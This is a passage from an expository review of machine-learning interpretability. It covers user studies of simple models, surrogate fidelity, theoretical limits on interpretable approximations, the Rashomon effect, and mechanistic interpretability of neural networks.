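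Poursabzi and colleagues suspected that seeing the weights kept people from noticing the odd layout, and that first working out the model's high figure pulled their own estimates towards it. The later experiments fit this explanation. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights then did not make their estimates worse. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

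Participants who saw only the predictions apparently assumed that the model would account for the apartment's strange layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. This wrong guess about the model helped them estimate the actual price better. Their better estimates therefore don't show that seeing the weights made other participants understand the model less. Noticing that a prediction is absurd requires knowledge of apartments as well as knowledge of the model, and an experiment that measures only the final estimate mixes the two.

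The result counts against recommending simple models on the ground that users will then catch errors. It also supports Krishnan's advice to pursue such aims directly, since a warning about unusual cases helped users more than seeing the formula did. But Poursabzi and colleagues came up with the example of the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights, from which they could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say that finding this out from a black box would have been harder. So understanding the function did help the researchers, who had time and were looking for mistakes, to find them.

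A different test of judgement also found no benefit from fewer features. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants saw explanations of two models and had to pick the more accurate one. The estimated effect of the number of features was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. The paper contrasts this with the finding that people simulate a model better when it has fewer features. The two results are compatible, because a short formula shows how a model weighs its inputs but not how often it is right.

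In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were more confident in the model's predictions than people who had the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed the predictions no more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not statistically significant.

### Comparing trees with other models

Comparisons between families of models matter most for a single scale of simplicity, but there are fewer of them. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of writing down a classifier. The participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models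 were equivalent, while the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. Decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case performed best.

The three formats can express the same function, so this result is more about representation than simplicity. It may not carry over to other tasks, since Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which users preferred trees to tables for games. People can also do well with a table on two of the three tasks without understanding the function as a whole, because they can just look up an entry.

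Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, came closest to testing a common measure. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, and gave them decision trees, linear classifiers and neural networks with only three units in the middle layer. For the last two, participants filled in blanks that led them through the arithmetic. Then one input changed, and they had to give the new answer without that guidance. Half the correct answers were yes and half no, so guessing would get about 50% right on each question.

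| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Linear classifier | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Most people would expect this order. The gap between linear classifiers and networks was not significant on the original input, where participants only had to follow instructions. It appeared when they had to reason about a change to the input, where they did no better than chance on networks. Simulating a prediction and answering a what-if question are therefore different abilities, even for the same person, model and input.

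Slack and colleagues proposed comparing models by the number of operations a computer performs to classify an input. This measure resembles Harman's count of steps and applies to any model. People took longer as the number of operations rose for all three kinds of model, but their accuracy fell only with trees and showed no clear trend with linear classifiers or networks. The operation counts of linear classifiers and networks also didn't overlap, so the experiment can't show whether people did worse with networks because these needed more operations or because they were networks. Separating these explanations would require comparing models from different families that need the same number of operations.

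Even if the measure passed that test, it would count only the work needed for one prediction, so the balanced tree with fifty thousand leaves would score as more interpretable than a linear model with twenty weights.

Some evidence contradicts the usual measures. In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022), participants had to predict a model's decisions from an explanation. They were significantly more accurate when the explanation included terms for pairs of features than when it was purely linear, although interactions make a model more complex by Molnar and colleagues' measures. One possible reason, given in the paper, is that a term for a pair shows people two features instead of one and so gives them more information. If so, the experiment shows that an explanation can be too short to be useful, and a measure that always scores shorter explanations as better will not detect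 this.

*Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) describes a model that adds a black-box remainder to the contributions from each feature. Participants rated a model with six visible contributions and a remainder of 10% of the prediction as easier to understand than a linear model with 14 features, although nothing in the linear model was hidden. When the remainder grew to 40%, the rating dropped. All the differences were small. The ratings measure what people feel comfortable with, but nobody tested whether those who preferred the model with a hidden part could predict its output.

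No measure of simplicity has yet predicted how well people perform with models from different families. People did better with trees than with linear classifiers in the one large comparison, and better with small linear models than with large ones in another experiment, but no number computed from the models accounts for both results. Such a number may still exist, but no experiments support using a formula to rank a ten-leaf tree against a ten-weight linear model.

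### Reading for the gist

One explanation for these mixed results is that counting a model's parts does not describe what people do when they read it. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people form two representations of the same information at once. The verbatim representation keeps the details, and the gist is a simple statement of what the information means for them. For example, a forecast might give a detailed distribution of rainfall for each hour, while a person going to the beach takes away "essentially no chance of rain".

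People prefer to decide by the gist, and experts do so more than novices in their own field. On this view, a short formula isn't interpretable just because it is short. Broniatowski objects that calling simpler models inherently more interpretable assumes that readers know what a linear model or a rule list is and can connect the technical terms to their own purposes. For example, a rule list can give the probability that a phone company's customers will leave under various contracts, but a manager still has to work out what to do about it.

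Broniatowski uses "interpretability" for something broader than functional interpretability. For him, an interpretation relates a model's output to the user's goals and values, while an explanation describes how the model produced that output. Someone who knows how the bank's score responds to income, but not whether 0.50 is a bad score, would understand the function but lack an interpretation in his sense. His report reviews research on texts, risks and medical decisions, and contains no new test of how people read predictors.

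The concept of gist is still useful here because it resembles De Regt's idea of recognising consequences without exact calculation. "More bathrooms always mean a much higher price" is a gist of the apartment model. A participant may grasp this pattern but guess a particular price badly, or guess the price well by multiplying carefully without noticing the pattern. Exact simulation tests verbatim knowledge, which may partly explain why success at it improved people's judgement so little.

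Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability applies to everyone, because people differ in their skill with numbers, background knowledge and willingness to think hard. He allows that there may be a measure for a given audience, defined relative to its expected skills and traits. The results for decision trees support his claim that people differ. Data-mining experts were right 89% of the time when finding an unusual property, while students using the same trees were right 64% of the time. Experts were also better at saying what would change an animal's class, by 96% to 83%. The two groups did equally well at checking statements, so expertise mattered for only some kinds of question.

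### One prediction or the whole function

Most of these tasks concern single predictions. Slack and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test global interpretability. Each question about aliens concerned one alien, and participants could see the rules as they answered. Someone could answer every question correctly and still be unable to say afterwards what the rules had in common.

A few tasks come closer to testing whether people understand the whole function. Respondents in the tree study had to scan most of the tree to find the unusual property of a class, and the number of leaves had more influence on this task than on the others. Size therefore seems to matter more when a question covers more of the tree, which gives some support to using size as a measure of functional interpretability. But this part of the study had only eight questions about four trees.

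In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model's prediction. Those with the visible two-feature model made estimates closer to the model's predictions. Poursabzi and colleagues suspect that these people had absorbed the weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, from earlier examples. If so, they had learned something about the function that they could apply to new cases.

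Muggleton and others turned this kind of carrying over into a formal definition in 2018. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, cite it against the claim that interpretability has no mathematical definition. The comprehensibility of a definition or program P for a population S is

C(S, P) = the average accuracy with which people from S classify new cases with P,

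where each person first studies P briefly and then works without seeing it again, and the cases are a random sample from everything P applies to. The average time people spend studying P is a separate quantity, the inspection time. The idea goes back to Donald Michie, who proposed in 1988 that the most demanding standard for machine learning is whether a system can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study only the data.

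Muggleton's group also defined a measure of simplicity called textual complexity, which counts every occurrence of a relation, function or variable in the program. The rule "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y" uses relations three times and variables six times, so its complexity is 9. Comprehensibility is defined separately, so experiments are needed to test whether textual complexity predicts it.

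This measure meets several of the demands on a formal criterion. It applies to both trees and linear classifiers, and it specifies the people concerned. Because users no longer have the model when they are tested, they can't score well by typing every question into a laptop. However, estimating the measure requires testing people each time, and the result depends on how P is written, since a better drawing of the same tree could raise the score.

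Random sampling can also make a model seem easier to understand than it is. Suppose the bank's model approves 99% of applicants and refuses the other 1% by a complicated rule. An officer who remembers only that nearly everyone gets a loan can predict approval every time and be right 99% of the time, so the model will count as almost perfectly comprehensible. If the bank instead tests the officer on equal numbers of approvals and refusals, the score drops to 50%. The bank could also ask which change would turn a refusal into an approval, or for which applicants income makes no difference, and the officer would be unable to answer.

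## Whether a simple model can stand in for a complex one

An officer who has learned a small decision tree can answer questions about the tree. If a neural network gives nearly the same scores, the officer can answer questions about the network too, without looking at its weights. Researchers call a simple model that imitates a complex one a surrogate, and its fidelity is how often, or how closely, it agrees with the original. If every complex predictor had a small and faithful surrogate, people could understand any predictor as a whole, whatever its form. The size of the smallest faithful surrogate might then serve as a formal criterion of interpretability.

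To build a surrogate, the bank runs the network on many applicants, records the scores, and trains a tree to reproduce them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that programs that search for the best small tree for a data set can also build surrogates, using the network's scores in place of the real outcomes. The bank can have the network score made-up applicants too, so it can generate as much training data as it needs.

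Some complex models have perfect surrogates. The survey cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed that any random forest or set of boosted trees can be converted into a single tree that computes exactly the same function and is as small as possible. But the smallest possible tree may be enormous. For example, a model made of five hundred one-split trees might have fifty different cutoffs on each of ten inputs, which divide each input into 51 intervals. If every combination of intervals has a different total score, the single tree needs 51^10 leaves, which is more than 100 million billion. The same model is far easier to read as ten curves, one for each input. A perfect surrogate can therefore be harder to understand than the original, so the useful question is whether a surrogate can be both small and faithful.

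### Trees of limited depth

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study this question for predictors with yes/no answers. Their surrogates are decision trees built from a fixed collection of simple questions, such as whether income is above some cutoff. A tree's complexity is its depth, the largest number of questions on any path. Its error is the probability that it disagrees with the predictor on an input drawn from the data.

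A predictor is approximable if, for every distribution of data and every error level ε above zero, some finite tree, however deep, has an error of at most ε. It is interpretable if the depth needed also has a limit, f(ε), that depends on the error level but not on the distribution. For each distribution, this limit has to hold only once ε is small enough. If it holds for every distribution and every ε, the predictor is uniformly interpretable.

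The main example is a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. The predictor outputs yes inside a disc of radius 1 and no outside it. Suppose a decision tree can test only the horizontal coordinate. The centre of the disc and a point two units above it have the same horizontal coordinate, so every such tree gives them the same output. If half the data sit at each point, each tree is wrong on half the data, so these trees cannot approximate the disc.

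This failure comes from ignoring one coordinate. An ordinary decision tree can test both coordinates and approximate the disc by covering it with small rectangles. A tree that can cut the plane along any straight line can also approximate the disc. But neither kind of tree has a fixed depth that is enough for all data. A fixed number of straight edges can't reproduce a circle exactly, and the closer the data lie to the circle, the more cuts the tree needs.

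A margin around the disc restores the limit. Suppose no data ever fall in the ring between radius 1 and radius 1.1. A regular octagon whose sides touch the disc has its corners 1.08 from the centre, so it fits inside the ring. A tree can check the eight sides one after another and answer no as soon as a point lies beyond one of them. It needs at most eight questions and makes no mistakes on such data. With a margin of 0.01 the polygon needs 23 sides, and with 0.0001 it needs 223.

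### Why there are only three cases

One might expect many cases between these extremes. For some predictors, each extra decimal place of accuracy might cost ten more questions, while for others it might double the depth. Bressan and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if the collection of questions has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different ways the questions can sort a set of points. Every predictor then falls into exactly one of three cases:

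1. It is not approximable.
2. It is approximable but not interpretable.
3. It is uniformly interpretable, and one constant depth is enough for every distribution and every error level.

The proof starts by requiring only that the error be at most 40%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Either a single depth *d* meets this requirement for every distribution, or no depth does.

Suppose instead that for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees up to that depth have an error above 40%. Then any proposed limit f on the depth needed for a given error fails on a mixture of such distributions, with weight 1/2 on the first, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. The *n*th distribution is chosen so that all trees up to depth f(0.4/2^n) have an error above 40% on it. Because that distribution has weight 1/2^n, a tree with a total error of at most 0.4/2^n must have an error of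 at most 40% on it, and so must be deeper than f(0.4/2^n). This is true for every *n*, so the limit fails at arbitrarily small errors, and the predictor is not interpretable.

Now suppose depth *d* is enough. Imagine a game in which one player picks an input, the other picks a tree of depth *d*, and the first player wins if the tree is wrong. However the first player mixes inputs, some tree is wrong at most 40% of the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then a mix of trees that is wrong at most 40% of the time on each input separately. If enough trees drawn from this mix take a vote, the majority is right on every input. The number of voters needed, *r*, depends on the collection of questions and not on the data or on ε. Attaching the trees below one another gives a single tree that counts the votes, with a depth of at most *r* × *d*. (Strictly, this works for a finite sample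 of inputs, but a large enough sample represents the whole distribution as closely as one likes, and *r* doesn't grow with the sample.)

The constant limits the tree's depth, but the tree can change with the required accuracy. In one of Bressan and colleagues' examples, the inputs are whole numbers, the predictor outputs yes only for 0, and each available question tests whether the input lies between 1 and some number *n*. Half the data are zeros, and the other numbers become rarer as they get larger. A tree with one question can reach any required accuracy if *n* is large enough, but no single tree works for every accuracy.

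### What the constant can hide

The three-way result is attractive as a formal criterion because it applies to any yes/no predictor, including a neural network, and the answer doesn't depend on the data or on anyone's choice of an acceptable error. But it guarantees only that a constant exists, and the constant may be far too large for a reader.

A related bound gives an idea of the numbers. For any collection of questions, if trees of depth *d* can always achieve an error of ½ − γ, then an error of ε requires a depth of at most

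(d ÷ 2γ²) × ln(1 ÷ 2ε).

If a single question always achieves an error of 40%, then *d* is 1 and γ is 0.1. The formula allows a depth of about 115 for an error of 5%, and about 196 for an error of 1%. Smaller trees may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them, and a tree of depth 115 can have 2^115 leaves.

The number of flat sides needed to approximate the ball grows quickly with the number of inputs. With a margin of 0.1, eight sides are enough in two dimensions. In ten dimensions, each side can cover less than one five-thousandth of the ball's surface before its edges stick out beyond the margin, so the shape needs more than 5,000 sides. In twenty dimensions, it needs more than 33 million. The ball with a margin is uniformly interpretable in all these cases.

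Depth is also an imperfect measure of size. For the octagon, a tree could use three questions to locate the right eighth of the plane and then check only the side in that eighth. This tree has depth 4 and 16 leaves, while a tree that checks the sides one at a time has depth 8 and 9 leaves. The first is twice as simple when measured by depth, but a reader may well prefer the second.

The definition excludes no function of yes/no features, because a tree that tests all *n* features can compute any such function exactly. Every such function is therefore uniformly interpretable with a constant of at most *n*. This includes the odd-number function on a hundred features, whose tree needs 2^100 leaves, and every neural network that classifies black-and-white 10-by-10-pixel images. Separating these predictors from a three-leaf tree would require a limit on the constant, which again means choosing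 a cutoff.

The answer also depends on the collection of questions, as the disc example showed. Bressan and colleagues require the collection to be simple, meaning that its VC dimension is finite. However, a collection of one question has a VC dimension of zero, even if the question is whether a billion-parameter network outputs yes. A tree of depth 1 that uses this question reproduces the network perfectly. A finite VC dimension limits the variety of the questions but not how hard each one is to understand, so someone still has to specify which questions people find simple.

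Bressan and colleagues extend the result from depth to a large class of complexity measures. A measure qualifies if it gives each basic question a complexity of 0, if joining two rules with "and" or "or" adds at most 1 to the sum of their complexities, and if negating a rule adds at most 1. The size of a logical circuit qualifies, as does a measure that gives every rule a complexity of 0, which they mention as an uninteresting extreme. The three cases therefore don't depend much on how one measures complexity, so we can't use the theorem to decide which measure is right.

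### Limits from program length

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, looks for limits that don't depend on a collection of questions. He treats an explanation of a predictor f as a function g that approximates it, and measures how complex each function is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. By his gap theorem, if g is simpler than f by more than a constant, the two functions give different outputs for at least one input.

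This follows almost directly from the definition. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function and have the same shortest program. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish how many inputs are affected or how large the differences are. Suppose the bank adds a random correction of at most 0.0001 to the linear score of each of a billion possible applicants. The shortest program for the new predictor is very long because it has to contain the corrections, yet the old two-weight formula is never wrong by more than 0.0001.

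Rao concludes from his results that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This may be true of some systems, but the gap theorem doesn't prove it, because the unavoidable error can be as small as it is in the bank's case.

Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero. This is true if every input has some chance of occurring, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the bank's predictor follows the linear formula for everyone who might apply and gives irregular scores to impossible applicants, such as ten-year-olds with twenty years in the same job. The linear formula then has an average error of zero, although it is much simpler than the predictor. Rao considers this case in his proof and argues that one could recover the predictor by adding the missing scores to the formula,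 which would give too short a description of the predictor. But the missing scores can require a description of any length, so there is no contradiction.

For smooth predictors, Rao gives a bound that depends on the number of inputs, *d*. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, and the scores at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. One can divide the space into small cubes and use the score at the centre of each cube throughout that cube. To keep the error within δ, one must divide each input's range into at least L√d/(2δ) equal parts. With L = 1 and δ = 0.05, a predictor with two inputs needs 15 × 15 = 225 cubes, while one with ten inputs needs 32^10, about a million billion.

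This shows how large an explanation might have to be, but many smooth predictors need far less. A constant score and a linear score both satisfy the condition and have short exact descriptions with any number of inputs. Rao states a matching lower bound for all smooth functions, which can't be right, since it would apply to the constant score too. A weaker claim holds for smooth functions built by placing a small bump or a small dip in each cube. There are far more of these functions than short programs, so most of them have no short approximation. Whether a trained network resembles these functions or the linear score is an empirical question.

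Rao's counting argument similarly shows that a yes/no function with completely random answers has no short, accurate surrogate. Any explanation up to about 18% of the length of the full list of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the list, which is too strong. A program could store 60% of the list and answer yes everywhere else, and it would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of the inputs. Trained predictors are not random, however, since they have to pick up regularities to predict anything.

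Finally, Rao compares global explanations with local ones, which only have to be accurate near one input. He argues that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where *r* is the radius of the neighbourhood. The proof is sound if *r* is at most δ/L, because the score then changes by no more than δ and a single number describes it. For larger neighbourhoods, he divides the neighbourhood into smaller regions but doesn't count the score stored for each region in the explanation's length. The result therefore covers only neighbourhoods in which the predictor hardly changes, where the explanation is "about the same score as this applicant" and doesn't tell applicants what would raise their score.

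### How faithful surrogates are in practice

Theory leaves open whether trained predictors have small surrogates, so the question has to be tested by building some. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with data from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 clinical variables for 19,435 patients. They trained four kinds of model to predict death, and death or dependency, within six months. They also made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, had to write a surrogate formula for each of the 32 models by querying it, without access to its internals. An analyst's surrogate served as a comparison.

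They measured fidelity by R², which is

1 − sum of (surrogate − model)² ÷ sum of (model − its average)².

A value of 1 means perfect agreement. They applied the measure to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted chance of a bad outcome to the predicted chance of a good one. The table also gives the accuracy of the models without flaws, measured by the C statistic, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the bad outcome than to one who didn't.

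| Model | C statistic (death or dependency; death) | R² of the language model's surrogate | R² of the analyst's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with some curves | 0.794; 0.794 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| GAM with up to ten pairwise interactions | 0.794; 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Boosted trees | 0.792; 0.792 | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.791; 0.789 | 0.941 | 0.925 |

These values are high, so even the networks were probably close to a sum of curves with some interactions. But the analyst's surrogate had 42 terms, and the language model's surrogates had a median of 128, of which about 25 were products of two inputs. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician couldn't read such a formula at a glance. For the neural networks, the language model's surrogates were still off by an average of 0.27 in log-odds, enough to change a predicted risk of 50% to 57%.

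Surrogate models in general involve a trade-off between size and fidelity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the usual aim as minimising the surrogate's unfaithfulness plus its complexity multiplied by a weight λ. Someone has to choose λ and a measure of complexity, so this approach has the same problems as measuring simplicity on one scale. The paper also warns that a global surrogate may miss differences in how the original model treats different groups of inputs.

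Local surrogates don't always avoid the problem. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) builds on LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. In tests on five data sets, local linear models quickly became less faithful as the network they imitated became more complex. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or dropped once the network had two or three layers. A hybrid of a tree and a neural network remained faithful, but it is presumably harder to read than either simple surrogate.

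### What a 95% faithful surrogate leaves unknown

A surrogate that agrees with a predictor on 95% of applicants may disagree on the 5% who matter most. One of the flaws that Liu and Yang planted reversed the effect of unconsciousness in a set of boosted trees. It changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but by 3.85 in log-odds on average, which is enough to turn a risk of 90% into one of 16%. A surrogate that copied everything except this flaw would match the model exactly for the other 99% of patients, but it would badly mislead a doctor about the model's predictions for unconscious patients.

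The language model did find this flaw in all three of its attempts, as it did for 23 of the 24 altered models. Its task was to list problems as well as write a surrogate, and the prompt named the kinds of problem to look for. The one flaw it missed was in a logistic regression, the kind of model for which its surrogates were most faithful. The formula probably showed the reversed effect, but the language model never reported it, and a faithful description doesn't help much if its reader overlooks the important part.

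A surrogate with high fidelity can also rely on the wrong input. Suppose that nearly all the bank's past applicants with an income under 30 rent their homes, and nearly all the others own theirs. If the network uses income, a surrogate that uses home ownership instead will agree with it for almost everyone. But the surrogate will be wrong about what happens when a tenant's income rises from 25 to 40. The two models differ mainly on applicants who are rare in the bank's past data, so their disagreement has little effect on a fidelity score computed from that data. The bank could reduce this problem by testing the surrogate on made-up applicants, including well-paid tenants.

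*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds a related gap between language models. Some researchers study an open model to learn about a closed one whose inner workings they can't see. Even when two models make similar predictions, they may differ in how much each part of the input contributes to those predictions. The paper recommends testing a surrogate for the kind of agreement the analysis needs.

### Using a simple model from the start

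Rudin, Semenova and their colleagues think that people often shouldn't imitate a complex model, because a simple model trained on the real outcomes would be just as accurate. Their argument relies on the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many data sets admit a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy. The collection of these models is called the Rashomon set.

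*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives a geometric argument for why a large Rashomon set, the set of accurate models, should contain simple ones. If every complex model has a simple one within some small distance of it, then every ball of that radius inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls that fit inside it.

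In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace large Rashomon sets to noise, where people with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler family of models, where a larger share comes close to the family's best accuracy.

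FICO's credit data support the argument. An eight-layer neural network predicted defaults with 72.2% accuracy, boosted trees with 72.3% and logistic regression with 73.1%. These figures varied by about two points between test samples. A tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%, and a GAM that used 11 features reached 72.4%. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black-box models, and the organisers thought that no model for this problem was both accurate and interpretable. Liu and Yang's stroke models also support the argument. Logistic regression was at least as accurate as the neural networks, though its curves and interactions meant it was not tiny.

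In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes how her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes from very noisy records. Neither boosting nor support vector machines did better than logistic regression. Power engineers could also comment on the readable model, which helped the team find problems in the data. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he considered only linear models and trees grown by the step-by-step algorithms of the 1980s. Computers can now search for the best small tree directly. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which is a sensible rule of thumb but not a tested measure of what people understand.

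However, matching a complex model's accuracy doesn't make a simple model a surrogate for it. Two models that are each right about 72% of applicants could disagree about as many as 56% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. The FICO models also relied on different inputs. Scrambling one measure of how much available credit people were using raised logistic regression's error by 23% but boosted trees' by only 3%. Someone who used the logistic regression to understand the boosted trees would overestimate how much they depend on that measure.

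Rudin and her colleagues accept that imitating an already chosen model generally does involve a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Many models fit the repayment records about equally well because the records are noisy. But the network always gives the same applicant the same score, so its scores contain no noise, and a surrogate has to match all their detail. The argument made by Rudin and her colleagues therefore helps a bank that is still choosing a model, but not a regulator who has to understand the network the bank already uses.

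Noise alone doesn't guarantee that a simple model is good enough. Suppose 60% of applicants repay if an odd number of five features are true, and 40% if the number is even. The outcomes are very noisy, but a tree that never tests all five features does no better than a coin toss, while the full tree with 32 leaves is right 60% of the time. The geometric argument assumes that simple models lie close to complex ones, and in this example they don't. Rudin states this condition, and the results on credit, criminal justice and health records suggest that it often holds for data in tables.

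Images and language are different, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both fields. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair, so the correct label involves almost no chance. Simple models can still work without noise if wide gaps separate the classes, which is why almost any method can classify the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. The margin around the disc made a small tree possible for a similar reason. But most tasks with images and text have no such gaps. Rudin and her colleagues recommend interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions. They make exceptions when a model is 100% accurate, as some that detect lesions in medical images are, when nobody needs a reason, and when there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

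## Whether neural networks can be understood as whole functions

For most tasks with images and language, no small model is as accurate as a large neural network, so anyone who wants to understand the most accurate predictor has to understand the network. Large networks do badly on all four dimensions that Räz drew from simpler models. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels supplies 150,528 inputs, and the largest networks have many billions of parameters. The effect of one input is far from linear and depends on many other inputs. For example, brightening a single pixel may change the output only if the surrounding pixels form the edge of an ear.

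A function can be comprehensible even if its features interact heavily. The odd-number function on a hundred features has as much interaction as a function can have, yet one sentence is enough to describe it. A neural network could have an equally short description that isn't obvious from its weights, and some researchers look for one by studying what happens inside the network.

### Why explanations of single predictions don't add up

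Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that most of explainable AI can't help people understand a whole system. LIME shows which inputs mattered for one prediction, and counterfactual explanations show what would have reversed one decision. Neither lets people predict how the system will behave in new situations, and Kästner and Crook think collecting many such explanations doesn't help.

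One of their examples is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them online. When researchers stuck a "phone" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary tests of reliability would not have revealed this. A local explanation could have highlighted the label, but only for someone who already had such a picture, and it would not have shown why CLIP relied on the label instead of the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made it easy to predict what CLIP would do with other labelled objects.

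This isn't true of every predictor, though Kästner and Crook treat it as a matter of principle. Three scores are enough to work out the rest of the bank's linear model, because its form is known. A network has no known form that would let anyone extend the explained cases to the rest. Suppose a classifier has 100 yes/no features, and each explanation covers one input and the 100 inputs that differ from it in a single feature. Covering all 2^100 inputs would take more than 10^28 explanations, and the result would be little better than a lookup table.

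### From mechanism to function

Kästner and Crook recommend mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a trained network much as biologists study an organism. Researchers break the network into parts, work out what each part does, and test their ideas by intervening on the parts.

Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Olah's team generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and used them to sort the neurons in the first five layers into families that respond to features such as lines, curves and colour contrasts. They then traced the connections that lead to the curve detectors. To rule out that the curve detectors were responding to particular curved objects, the team tested these neurons on artificial curves with different colours and fills. One team member also set the weights of a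 similar circuit by hand, and its responses closely resembled the original's. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a short description is enough: detectors for simple stripes combine into detectors for lines and rough curves, which combine into detectors for curves.

An account of how InceptionV1 detects curves explains a mechanism, but not yet the predictor in Räz's sense. Someone who knows it still can't say which photographs the network will classify as dogs. Kästner and Crook want to explain how AI systems work as a whole, but their example is good evidence that the method works on part of a system.

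People can understand a function from an account of its mechanism only if the account runs from the inputs to the output and omits nothing that makes much difference. They must also be able to draw conclusions from the account without running the network. A pseudo-random number generator fails this second condition, even when its mechanism is fully described.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a case that meets these conditions for one narrow task. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on Python code. It had to close a list with one bracket if the list was flat and two if it was nested. They found that one part of the network produces a signal at each opening bracket. Another part averages this signal over all the preceding text, and a third compares the average with a threshold.

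Gao and colleagues used this account to predict two ways to make the network fail. A very long list should dilute the average, making the network close a nested list with only one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average, making the network close a flat list with two. Both predictions were correct, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability. These are what-if inferences about inputs and outputs, and someone who didn't know the mechanism would probably have had no reason to test them.

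### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a certain algorithm. It compares their intermediate steps as well as their outputs, whereas a surrogate only has to imitate the network's outputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this comparison can establish.

One of their tasks presents four items in two pairs. The correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. To test whether a network does this, a researcher runs it on two inputs, takes the part of its internal state that supposedly records whether the first pair match, and moves it from one run to the other. The output should then change exactly as the algorithm's output would under the same swap. The share of swaps that produce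 the predicted output measures how well the network and the algorithm correspond.

The relevant information may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform the internal state with a function called an alignment map, which is usually linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof has five assumptions:

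- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer can still lead to every possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if different inputs produce different activations in every layer, a complicated enough map can recover the input from those activations and compute the algorithm itself.

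The experiments support this. On the task with four items, linear maps matched the pair-checking algorithm well in the early layers of a three-layer network but much less well in the last. Flexible maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence that the network keeps this information in its early layers. Even untrained networks with random weights reached a match of over 80%. Sutter and colleagues also tested the Pythia language models on completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Flexible maps matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to models with random weights. In the one model whose training they followed in detail, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training.

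The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In practice, one match failed. The score for an algorithm that first copies one of the four items never rose much above 50%, probably because the map was still too small. But overfitting can't explain the high scores, since Sutter and colleagues measured them on examples they hadn't used to fit the maps.

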